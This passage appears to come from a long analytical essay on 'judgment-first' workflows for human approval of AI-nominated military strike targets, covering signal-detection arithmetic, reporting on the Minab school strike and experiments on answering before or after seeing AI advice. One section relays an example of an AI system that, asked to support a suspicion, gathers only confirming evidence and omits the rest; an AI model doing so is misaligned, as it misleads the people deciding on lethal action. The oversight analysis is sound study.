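where h stands for the human and m for the machine. The best method is to give each impression a weight in proportion to that observer's d′ and add them up. Suppose the approver is right on 80% of cases and the machine on 90%, with half of the cases being real targets and both kinds of error equally common. Their d′ values are 1.68 and 2.56, and the team's is √(2.83 + 6.57) = 3.07, which makes it right on about 94%. The error rate falls from the machine's 10% to about 6%.

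All of that gain comes from the confidence ratings. If the approver and the machine share only their verdicts, "launcher" or "not a launcher", the best policy is to follow the machine whenever they disagree, because it is more accurate. The team then errs on 10% of cases, the same as the machine alone. If the approver also records a confidence level, such as 95% or 55%, a confident approver can outweigh a hesitant machine. This is the strongest reason for putting a confidence number in the locked record, but the number helps only if approvers who write 95% are right far more often than those who write 55%.

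Here too, the gain shrinks when the approver's and the machine's impressions are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the team's d′ drops from 3.07 to about 2.60 and its error rate rises to 9.6%. Adding the person then improves accuracy very little, even with perfect weighting.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid between participants. Participants using the aid always performed worse than an optimal strategy would have, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when help is most useful. The researchers call the loss of accuracy substantial and attribute it to participants not relying more on the aid when it was more reliable or the task was harder.

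In the truck example, the machine's judgment should ideally get about one and a half times the weight of the approver's. If the machine improved from 90% to 95% accuracy, its weight should rise to about double the approver's. The study suggests that people raise it too little, or not at all.

This is a problem for a judgment-first workflow, which is meant to protect the person's own view. If approvers already give good advice too little weight, asking them to commit early could make them give it even less. A formula could combine the approver's locked confidence with the machine's score, but its output would be a new machine recommendation that includes the approver's own number, and the approver would probably accept it without resistance. It is probably better to use the two numbers to decide which disagreements deserve another drone pass. The experiment also treats accuracy as the only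 goal, but a command that fears killing civilians more than losing a launcher may be content with an approver who gives too little weight to the machine's reasons to fire.

### The nomination is already a recommendation

Without the label, the approver still knows that somebody picked this truck. If nine nominations in ten are correct, an approver who knows this has good reason to expect a launcher before the video starts. Suppose what the video shows is three times as likely if the truck is a tanker as if it is a launcher. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a launcher then fall to 3 to 1, so the approver should still put 75% on "launcher". This reasoning is sound, but the recorded judgment now partly reflects the machine's nomination, so the same evidence is counted twice when the recommendation agrees.

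One remedy is to first ask the approver only what the images show, not how likely the truck is to be a valid target. Another is to mix in ordinary sites that nobody nominated. If half the files in the queue are such fillers, the starting odds of a valid target fall to 9 to 11, and after watching the same video the approver would put the probability at about 21%. Fillers use up time, and the system must ensure that no one can fire on one by mistake.

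A filler does not help with the targets and alternatives that never reach the queue. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the approver sees several plausible targets and gives the highlighted one too much weight. Training approvers to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but in the triage trap they can still only approve or reject the one file they are shown.

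Talbert gives an example from an exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's software was searching hotel surveillance feeds for a person, who left by a side door with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked that feed below others with more confident matches, so nobody looked at it. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, and only then did an analyst rewind the footage and find them by their uneven walk. No part of the system had malfunctioned. A judgment-first step would not have helped, because it would have applied only to the feeds that the software promoted.

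Software also highlights what its owners set it to find. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, as saying that armed forces use these systems mainly for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". He complains that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. A list built for volume does not include the option of leaving a target alone, or of watching the truck to see where it goes.

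Commanders have never seen every option. In earlier wars, staff officers discarded most of them, so the triage trap is an old problem that now happens faster. But a commander could ask a staff officer why a site was not on the list, and the officer might remember. Summers argues that most earlier military technology carried out a decision a person had already made or supplied information for one, while a targeting system produces the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it. That seems right for ranking, because nobody may ever look at the items at the bottom.

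Blinding only the approver also leaves the earlier steps of the chain unchanged. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists six stages of targeting, from designating a target to approving it, and a person would judge without the machine's answer at only one of them. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must present competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. The truck's file would then have to include the second-best explanation (a water tanker) and at least one option other than a strike. It would also help if someone occasionally sampled the discarded items, because otherwise there is no record of what the approver missed.

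### When both judges use the same bad record

Palantir's new feature was prompted by a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times relies largely on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

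The school occupied land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that builders had walled it off and given it separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database that informs targeting. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven under that classification, and it was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day.

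Nobody has established what part the software played. The officials said that some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites a former senior defense official who told the Washington Post that people should not assume Maven nominated the school, since the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Maven may only have passed on a human error, and perhaps moved the school up a target list.

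Whether judging first would have saved the school depends on what the approver would have seen. If the file had described the site as a Guard naval facility and hidden only Maven's ranking, the approver would probably have recorded "military compound". Once the ranking appeared, the log would have shown that the two judgments matched, even though both came from the same old database entry.

If the file had held recent, dated images and no classification, the approver would have had to decide what the place was while looking at a soccer pitch and play markings. A hurried officer might still have missed them, but there would have been a real chance of noticing them. The workflow therefore has to hold back old human labels as well as new machine ones, as the forensic procedure would also recommend. It has to show the age of each image too, because an approver who judges an unlabeled picture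 from 2012 will still see a military compound.

When the machine and the approver rely on the same record, they can be wrong together more often. Suppose the machine still errs in 10% of cases and the approver in 20%, and a stale record misleads both in 5% of cases. If their remaining errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 5.8% of cases, nearly three times the 2% that independent judges would produce. Changing the order of the screens can't bring that below 5%, because the approver's judgment relies on the same record as the machine's even when it is made first.

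A judge with different information would bring it down. The Pentagon used to have such judges, in teams that worked to limit civilian harm and mapped the civilian surroundings of targets. According to the officials, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site, but it would at least have drawn on something other than the targeting database.

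Evidence that looks raw may also contain an earlier machine's answer, as the intelligence report on the Chinese ship did. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, notes that CNN's sources said such errors were not uncommon across the intelligence community. Each item of evidence therefore needs a label showing whether software wrote, translated or summarized it. Someone has to add the label when the item enters the system, because nobody can reliably add it later.

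### When the machine follows the person

Judging first keeps the machine's recommendation from influencing the operator's initial judgment, but that judgment can then influence the machine's answer. Andrew Moore, who was Central Command's first AI adviser, described how this might happen in an interview in November 2026. The account comes from an article whose Persian title translates roughly as *Centcom's warning shows that the danger of AI is made-to-order evidence*, published by the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet hostile to the US military. The article paraphrases Moore, so his wording may have been different.

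In Moore's example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby is connected to military activity. Instead of testing the idea, this person asks an AI system to find evidence for it. Within seconds the system could return 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, and the house could still be the wrong one. The system could do this without inventing anything, by collecting only the evidence that fits, as the user asked, and leaving out the rest.

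The Young Journalists Club article adds that 15,000 items are not 15,000 confirmations, since many may come from one original source. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many items the same search would return for an innocent house. If black pickups are common in the district, a search around any house there might produce about 15,000 sightings, calls and journeys that "fit", and the count would not help distinguish a target from an innocent house. Running the same search on several ordinary houses nearby would test this.

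In a judgment-first workflow, the approver's locked record could easily become the starting point for the machine's search for evidence. The approver writes "launcher, 70%", and a program looks for support for it. The two judgments will then agree and share nearly all their errors, because the machine has copied the person rather than the other way round. To prevent this, the system has to lock the machine's answer before the approver records one, or at least produce it without access to the approver's record. Any later search should look for evidence against the judgment as well as for it, and should group items that share a source.

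According to the same article, Moore told Federal News Network in October that AI's speed should give people more time for judgment instead of replacing it. He said he wants them to be able to check the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before the final decision. For the house with the pickup, that would mean tracing a few dozen of the 15,000 items back to their sources, which is slow work that the search doesn't speed up.

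## Experiments on judging before or after the machine

To test whether judging first reduces the overlap between human and machine errors, researchers give two groups the same cases and the same machine answers. One group records an answer before seeing the machine's, and the other sees the machine's answer along with the case. Radiologists call the first method sequential reading and the second simultaneous reading. These experiments have mostly involved doctors, students and online volunteers, so applying the results to approvers takes some guesswork.

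People who answer first tend to agree with the machine less. This helps when the machine is wrong and hurts when it is right. Let G be the percentage points of accuracy a group gains by answering first when the advice is wrong, L the points it loses when the advice is correct, and w the share of advice that is wrong. Then

change in accuracy = w × G − (1 − w) × L

Answering before seeing the machine's advice raises overall accuracy only if the share of cases with wrong advice, w, is larger than L / (G + L), where G is the accuracy gained on those cases and L is the accuracy lost on the rest. Suppose a group gains 10 points when the advice is wrong and loses 2 when it is right. The break-even share is then 2/12, or about 17%. If the machine errs in half of cases, the group gains 4 points overall, but if it errs in 10%, the group loses 0.8. Answering first can therefore look better in a laboratory,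 where often half of the advice is wrong, than it would with a fielded system that errs less often.

Air traffic controllers' task of spotting aircraft on conflicting courses is fairly close to an approver's work. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people doing this task with a decision aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. He wanted to know whether people treat an aid's output as advice or respond to it more or less directly. Approvers who respond directly have the most to gain from judging the target before they see the machine's recommendation.

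### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. For each of 40 dog X-rays, each radiologist marked 33 possible findings as present or absent and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI tool gave a likelihood for each finding and put a red triangle beside any it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight entered their own answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's and could revise theirs.

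The researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had marked it. They chose many images on which those experts had disagreed. About 7% of the possible findings were present. The AI was right on 94% of its calls, but mostly because it correctly left absent findings unmarked. Of the findings it flagged, 48% were absent.

The radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with it on 91% of findings, and those who answered before seeing it agreed on 89%. The gap is small because most findings were absent and both groups marked them absent. Among the findings the AI flagged, the radiologists who saw its output immediately marked 71% as present, and those who answered first marked 65%.

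The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings near the 60% cut-off. A finding that the AI scored at 58% should look much like one it scored at 62%, but only the second got a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present, and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Radiologists who answered first almost never changed an answer once the triangles appeared, so most of their increase must come from the X-rays. In the researchers' model, the jump at the cut-off is 24 points for those who saw the AI's output at once and 11 for those who answered first, which leaves roughly 13 points as the influence of the triangle.

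Seeing the AI first made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists who saw it at once accepted 67% of the AI's flags on these findings, and those who answered first accepted 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists worked harder on the dangerous findings. If approvers do the same, the order would matter most in routine strikes. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs a new test.

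They also separately analyzed the findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the correct answer is known most reliably. When the AI was right, the radiologists who saw its answer at once were right 96% of the time and those who answered first 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. So G is 4 points, L is 2, and the break-even share of wrong advice is one third. The AI's error rate was far below that, and the group that answered first was slightly less accurate across all findings (90% against 91%).

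An approver, though, sees only cases that someone has nominated, whereas the radiologists also had to judge everything the AI had left unflagged. The 2-point loss came from those unflagged cases, where the radiologists who answered first more often marked a finding that was absent (6% against 4%). The flagged findings are therefore the better comparison. The radiologists who answered first rejected 8% of correct flags, against 11% for the others, and accepted 36% of wrong flags, against 41%. They were slightly better at telling correct flags from wrong ones (a d′ of about 1.8 against 1.5), but the rates have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. On the harder findings, the group that answered first accepted fewer flags, but the experts disagreed too much about those findings to establish whether this was an improvement.

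Less encouragingly, these radiologists made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those the AI had disagreed with. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so they gave up some accuracy by ignoring it. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases, against 22% for the radiologists who had seen the AI from the start. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 to 7 points, but the direction is a problem for a judgment-first workflow, in which a disagreement should prompt the team to look again.

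Answering first took no measurable extra time. The median time per image was 139 seconds in one group and 152 in the other, and the averages were 189 and 191. Individual radiologists' times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the radiologists who answered first rated the AI lower for speeding up their work, at 2.5 out of 7 against 4.2 in the other group. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists who considered three ways to reduce anchoring also worried about longer procedures and disagreed about whether diagnoses would improve.

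Nineteen people is a small sample, and the researchers estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they expected. They review earlier studies with lay participants, which also gave weak or mixed results. One found marginal gains in accuracy from answering first, another found no difference, and Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice.

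### Student teachers and persuasive mistakes

The effect was much larger in an experiment with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave each of them 12 short classroom cases. For each case, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

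GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that six of the 12 each participant saw contained one central mistake in otherwise professional prose. In one case, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The wrong recommendation described the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on students at random. One group answered, saw the recommendation and then gave a final answer. A second group saw the recommendation first, answered, reread the case and answered again. A third group had no AI.

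When the advice was wrong, 53.5% of final answers were correct in the group that answered first, compared with 37.3% in the group that saw the advice first. The answer-first group copied the wrong recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, and the advice-first group did so in 46.8%. People who answered first did about as well with wrong advice as people without AI, so answering first seems to have removed most of the harm. When the advice was correct, the answer-first group scored 65.2% and the advice-first group 66.2%, both better than people without AI.

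On these raw figures, G is 16.2 points and L is 1 point, so answering first would raise overall accuracy with any machine that errs on more than about 6% of cases. But L is uncertain. Yan did not design the experiment to show that the two orders are equally good when the advice is correct, and he warns against reading it that way. His model, which adjusts for each person's earlier scores, gives a loss of about 4.5 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 12 to a gain of 3. The break-even error rate is about 22% if the loss is 4.5 points and about 44% if it is 12. For a machine that errs on one case in ten, the experiment is therefore too imprecise to show whether answering first raises or lowers accuracy.

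Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the student teachers kept using the advice. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases after correct advice, and from right to wrong in 10.3% after wrong advice. These rates do not fit easily with the final scores. If participants had moved only toward the advice, their first answers would have been right about 64% of the time before wrong advice and 46% before correct advice, although nobody had seen any advice yet. The numbers fit only if participants also moved against the advice fairly often, so some of the changes were probably second thoughts or guesses, and the 19.5% may overstate how much people learned from the AI.

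Order may have mattered more here than with the X-rays because the student teachers were beginners and the advice was a fluent argument rather than a score and a triangle. A nomination drafted by a language model resembles such an argument, so an approver reading it may be closer to the student teachers than to the radiologists. Still, the student teachers' choices had no consequences for a real class, and the panel that chose the correct answers had also reviewed the recommendations.

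### A program that compares the two answers

The order of the judgments seems to matter less when the procedure forces a comparison between them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two versions of a diagnostic procedure with 70 clinicians. An AI system gave its opinion before the clinician did in one version and afterwards in the other. In both, the AI then wrote a synthesis that listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and commented on the differences.

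In the trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual reference sources, according to a published summary. With 70 clinicians, a 3-point gap is probably too small to show that one order is better. The gain over the usual sources was larger than in the earlier trial of GPT-4, where physicians who simply had access to the model did little better than those without it. The cases and software differed, so the two trials are not strictly comparable, but the list of disagreements may have helped more than the choice of who went first.

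The veterinary radiologists had no such list, so they had to find their disagreements with the AI among 33 items per image, then decide whether each was worth reopening. A targeting team could use the list, but the synthesis is itself a machine recommendation, written with knowledge of the approver's answer. A confident paragraph explaining why the truck is a launcher after all could undo the effect of answering first. A plain list of differences, each linked to the relevant frame of video, would carry less of that risk.

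### How a recommendation lowers the bar

A recommendation can change an approver's decisions without making them better or worse at telling launchers from tankers. That ability is d′. How much evidence someone needs before saying yes is a separate quantity, the criterion c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real targets that the approver accepts, F is the share of non-targets that the approver accepts, and z converts both as it does for d′. An approver who accepts 80% of real targets and 20% of non-targets has a c of 0. A higher c means the approver is more cautious about accepting targets, and a negative c means the approver leans towards accepting them.

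Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both numbers with 290 online volunteers, who saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and some saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A last group, which resembles an approver under full blinding, saw the evidence and the uncertainties but no recommendation.

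Compared with having no help, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The evidence-only display did not lower it significantly. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the conditions. If the approver who accepts 80% of real targets and 20% of non-targets lowered c by 0.34, they would accept 88% of real targets and 31% of non-targets. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would fall only from 80% to 79%, but wrong strikes would rise by about half.

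The extra source data in the Israeli experiments may have lowered participants' criterion, as explanations did in Benk and Miller's puzzles. Volunteers in the puzzles who knew more about the subject had a higher d′, but recommendations shifted their criterion as much as other volunteers'. None of the volunteers were professionals, so the puzzles do not show how trained targeteers would react.

People also took longer with the evidence-only display, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. The researchers did not test having people work through the evidence alone before they see a recommendation.

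The order of the documents in a file can also influence judgment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products sold on Amazon. Participants read a description of each product, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. The summary influenced people more if they read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and could overturn an impression left by the summary. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

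Opinions about a dog leash have no right answer, so Wang and colleagues measured influence rather than accuracy. Their result suggests putting the video and the original intercepts before any summary in the approver's file. It also gives some hope when the summary has to come first, provided the approver then reads the underlying material. An approver who skips that material would get no correction, and asking whether the summary influenced them would not reveal much.

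### An old judgment and a ten-second limit

In a fast campaign, approvers may judge a target themselves long before they see it again with a machine's label. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only 10 seconds each for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

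This experiment shows how much weight specialists gave the AI's estimate relative to their own, but it doesn't test order because everyone judged alone first. In the model, the specialists' earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41 without the time limit. With the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

The AI reduced the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted how often the AI moved a specialist's estimate across 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells a sample needs for a certain genetic test. This happened in 67 of 560 judgments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but an approver also makes a yes-or-no decision, and better estimates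 on average don't necessarily make such decisions better.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. That is a share of all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Specialists abandoned a correct answer 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it, but their estimates after these reversals were further off under the limit, by 28 points on average compared with 19. If approvers respond similarly, a judgment recorded at an earlier review will give limited protection, and they would need to judge the evidence again before the label appears.

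### The case for seeing the advice first

Committing to an answer can also make people underuse good advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half gave their own estimate, saw five estimates from other people, and then gave a final one. The other half saw six estimates from other people, but a letter replaced the name of the food, as in "the number of calories in one serving of K".

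The students who could not see the food made better final estimates, which were off by 66 calories on average, against 76 for those who had answered first. The students who answered first had been off by 91 on their own, so the advice helped them, but they kept their original number in more than half of the cases. With six opinions available, they did about as well as a simple average of two. An average of all six would have been off by 55. The students who could not see the food were nonetheless less confident.

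The effect does not seem to depend on writing an answer down. In a second study with 89 students, nobody gave a first estimate, and the errors were again 76 calories for the half who knew the food and 66 for the half who did not. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people who know what they are judging silently form an opinion and then favor the advice closest to it. This weakens one argument for showing the machine's answer first, that approvers will be more open to it if they have not committed themselves, because they form a view as soon as they see the video.

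To get the full benefit of blinding, a command would have to hide the target from the approver. Hiding the item being judged worked in the calorie experiment because no student's guess deserved more weight than another's, and averaging several independent guesses cancels much of the error. But an approver who cannot see the evidence can only pass on what others have concluded.

The experiment does show that answering first is a poor choice when the machine is much more accurate than the approver and the two tend to err on different cases. The approver's own answer then deserves little weight, but people who have already formed an answer give it too much. In a companion paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found a milder remedy than the blindfold. Participants asked to estimate from another person's perspective weighted the available opinions more evenly and were more accurate. After showing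 the machine's answer, a judgment-first screen could prompt the approver to say what a colleague who had seen both answers would conclude. It is not yet known whether that helps with a single machine adviser.

### When answering first improves accuracy

The comparisons that measured accuracy in both arrangements come out as follows.

| Study and cases | Sample | Share of advice that was wrong | Answered first | Saw advice first or at once | Time |
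|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, AI wrong | 19 veterinary radiologists | 6% of all calls, 48% of flags | 66% right | 62% right | No clear difference |
| The same, AI right | | | 94% right | 96% right | |
| Yan, advice wrong | 148 student teachers | 50% | 54% right | 37% right | – |
| The same, advice correct | | | 65% right | 66% right | |
| Everett and colleagues, all cases | 70 clinicians | – | 82% right | 85% right | – |
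| Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, human advice | 67 students | – | Off by 76 calories | Off by 66 calories, food hidden | – |

Answering first clearly improved accuracy only for the student teachers, and only when the advice was wrong. They had all the relevant evidence, the wrong advice was persuasive, and they remained willing to change their minds. The veterinary radiologists also had the evidence, but they treated their first answer as final, so answering first mainly lowered their agreement with the AI. In the calorie experiment, the students knew little that the advisers didn't, and their own opinions mostly hindered them.

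An approver who gets recent, readable video and a well-written but mistaken nomination is in roughly the same position as the student teachers. One who gets a blurred still and a highly reliable sensor reading is closer to the calorie students, and would probably do better to give the machine more weight. Commands could check which case applies by testing approvers, with and without the recommendation on the screen, on old targets whose identity has since been confirmed.

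An accuracy score also weights both kinds of error equally, which a command may not. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and answering first affects approvers as Yan's model estimates it affected the student teachers. It would prevent about 16 wrong strikes and lose about 40 correct targets, or 2.5 for each wrong strike prevented. The indiscriminate extra step in the earlier example lost 10 to 18 correct targets for each wrong strike prevented. Even at the pessimistic end of Yan's range, where answering first lowers accuracy on correct advice by 12 points, the ratio would be about 7.

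## Forced pauses, written reasons and other cognitive forcing functions

Having approvers judge a target before they see the machine's recommendation is one way to make them think before accepting it. Other cognitive forcing functions add a step before approvers can press "accept", such as waiting, writing a reason or opening a list of evidence. A command can usually add such a step to existing software more easily than it can remove every machine answer from a target file, but a hurried approver can also get past it more easily.

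### From the clinic to the screen

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, trace cognitive forcing functions to medical research on diagnostic errors, including a 2003 paper by Pat Croskerry on "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinicians. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain after a heavy meal may settle on indigestion within seconds. A forcing function interrupts at that moment, for example by requiring the doctor to write down why this is not a heart attack. Other examples are checklists and the diagnostic time-out, a pause before the doctor commits to a diagnosis. According to studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite, interrupting doctors while they decide improves accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

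The theory behind these devices distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. People make most decisions with fast thinking because it usually works and slow thinking is tiring. An experienced analyst who recognizes a launcher at a glance is often right, but when the screen shows a machine's label, the analyst may glance at the label instead of the vehicle. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely weigh each recommendation separately, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. An explanation beside the recommendation can then raise their trust even if they do not check it.

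Buçinca and colleagues write that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If Sánchez is right that the two causes contribute about equally, forcing functions can address only about half of diagnostic errors.

### Five devices and how a hurried user gets past them

The simplest device is a delay before the advice. When the approver opens a file, the video and map appear at once, but the machine's recommendation stays hidden for perhaps 30 seconds. The approver starts to form a view during the wait and can then compare the recommendation with it. But a hurried approver with ten files waiting can open several, let the timers run together and come back when all the recommendations are showing. A timer that locks the accept button after the recommendation appears gives even less protection, because the approver spends the wait looking at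 the machine's answer. A legal minimum review time would have the same weakness.

A second design shows the approver the evidence but reveals the recommendation only when they press a button. In theory, someone who has asked for advice will read it with a question in mind. The design might also reduce algorithm aversion, since Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. But an approver can press the button as soon as the file opens, which makes the design work like an ordinary display. An approver who never presses it will miss anything that only the machine detected.

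Approvers can be required to write a one-sentence reason before accepting a target. This should prevent approvals by people who could not say what they saw, and it leaves a record. But approvers can easily satisfy the requirement with a stock phrase such as "Visual match with launcher", which fits almost any launcher nomination, or by copying the machine's own explanation. Asking what else the object could be, and which detail rules that out, makes a reason harder to fake because the answer should change from one truck to the next.

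In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this device. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick the five best of ten job applicants for each of two posts, using a dashboard that scored the applicants. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated another, which participants could discover only on the more detailed pages. Before starting, one group read that data protection law made them responsible for checking the scores and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

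This group did not check significantly more than the control group, and it did not choose better. It picked 4.16 correct applicants out of five for the first post, against 4.10 in the control group, and 4.19 against 4.46 for the second. Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also never collected the promised justification, so the experiment tested the effect of expecting to explain oneself rather than of writing a reason for each case. In earlier flight-simulator research that Kupfer and colleagues cite, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

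A third group read a warning that the dashboard could make errors. They opened more detailed pages in both tasks, and the increase was significant on some measures, but they did not pick more correct applicants. They still rated their own decisions higher than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). A safeguard could similarly make approvers feel more careful without improving their decisions, and they might then defend a wrong decision more firmly.

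A checklist of evidence viewed keeps the accept button locked until the approver has opened, say, the full video, the newest image and the casualty estimate. It should prevent approvals based on the summary alone. Kupfer and colleagues did not test such a checklist, but they found that participants who opened more of the applicants' profile pages, and spent longer on them, chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Those participants chose to look, however. An approver whom the software forces to open a video can close it at once, and the log will show the same click as if they had watched it. The software could require the video to play to the end, but that would not show whether anyone was watching.

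A partial explanation gives the approver some of the machine's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. For the truck, the system might report two features typical of a launcher, mark the first and ask the approver to find the second. An approver who cannot find it has a reason to doubt the label. A hurried approver will click on the most likely-looking shape, or accept the label if the system does not require an answer.

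*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and three colleagues, reports two experiments on partial explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People given a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people given none, but full explanations worked better still. In these tasks, withholding part of the explanation seems to have hurt people's decisions more than the extra thinking helped.

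### The meal experiment

The main evidence for forcing functions comes from the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 online workers. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as rice, and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little.

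The researchers compared six designs. In one, participants had no AI. In two others, they immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. The other three were forcing functions: participants clicked a button to see the advice, waited 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, or gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Each person used two designs and judged 12 scored meals with each, three of them with wrong advice.

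| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start found the right ingredient in only 8% of meals, compared with 49% for people without AI. The forcing functions made up a little less than half of that difference.

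Over all meals, the forcing functions made no significant difference compared with ordinary explanations. The advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, and the table allows an estimate for the rest. When the AI was right, people found the ingredient in about 72% of meals with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing functions. The forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 5 when it was right. By the break-even formula for answering first, they would help only if the machine erred on more than 5/24, or about 21%, of cases. With a machine that errs on 10%, they would lower accuracy by almost 3 points. The 5-point loss is small enough to be chance, though.

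The three devices did not differ significantly, but probably fewer than 50 people used each one. That is too few to rank the devices or to show that a 30-second wait protects people as well as answering first.

According to the paper's summary, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings are less clear. When asked if they would like to use the system frequently, participants rated the forcing functions 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary designs 3.78, which is not a significant difference. They did find the forcing functions more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The trade-off appears mainly in the correlations, since people who did better on the meals with wrong advice tended to trust and like the system less. Dislike of the extra work could explain this, but people who caught the AI's mistakes also had a good reason to trust it less.

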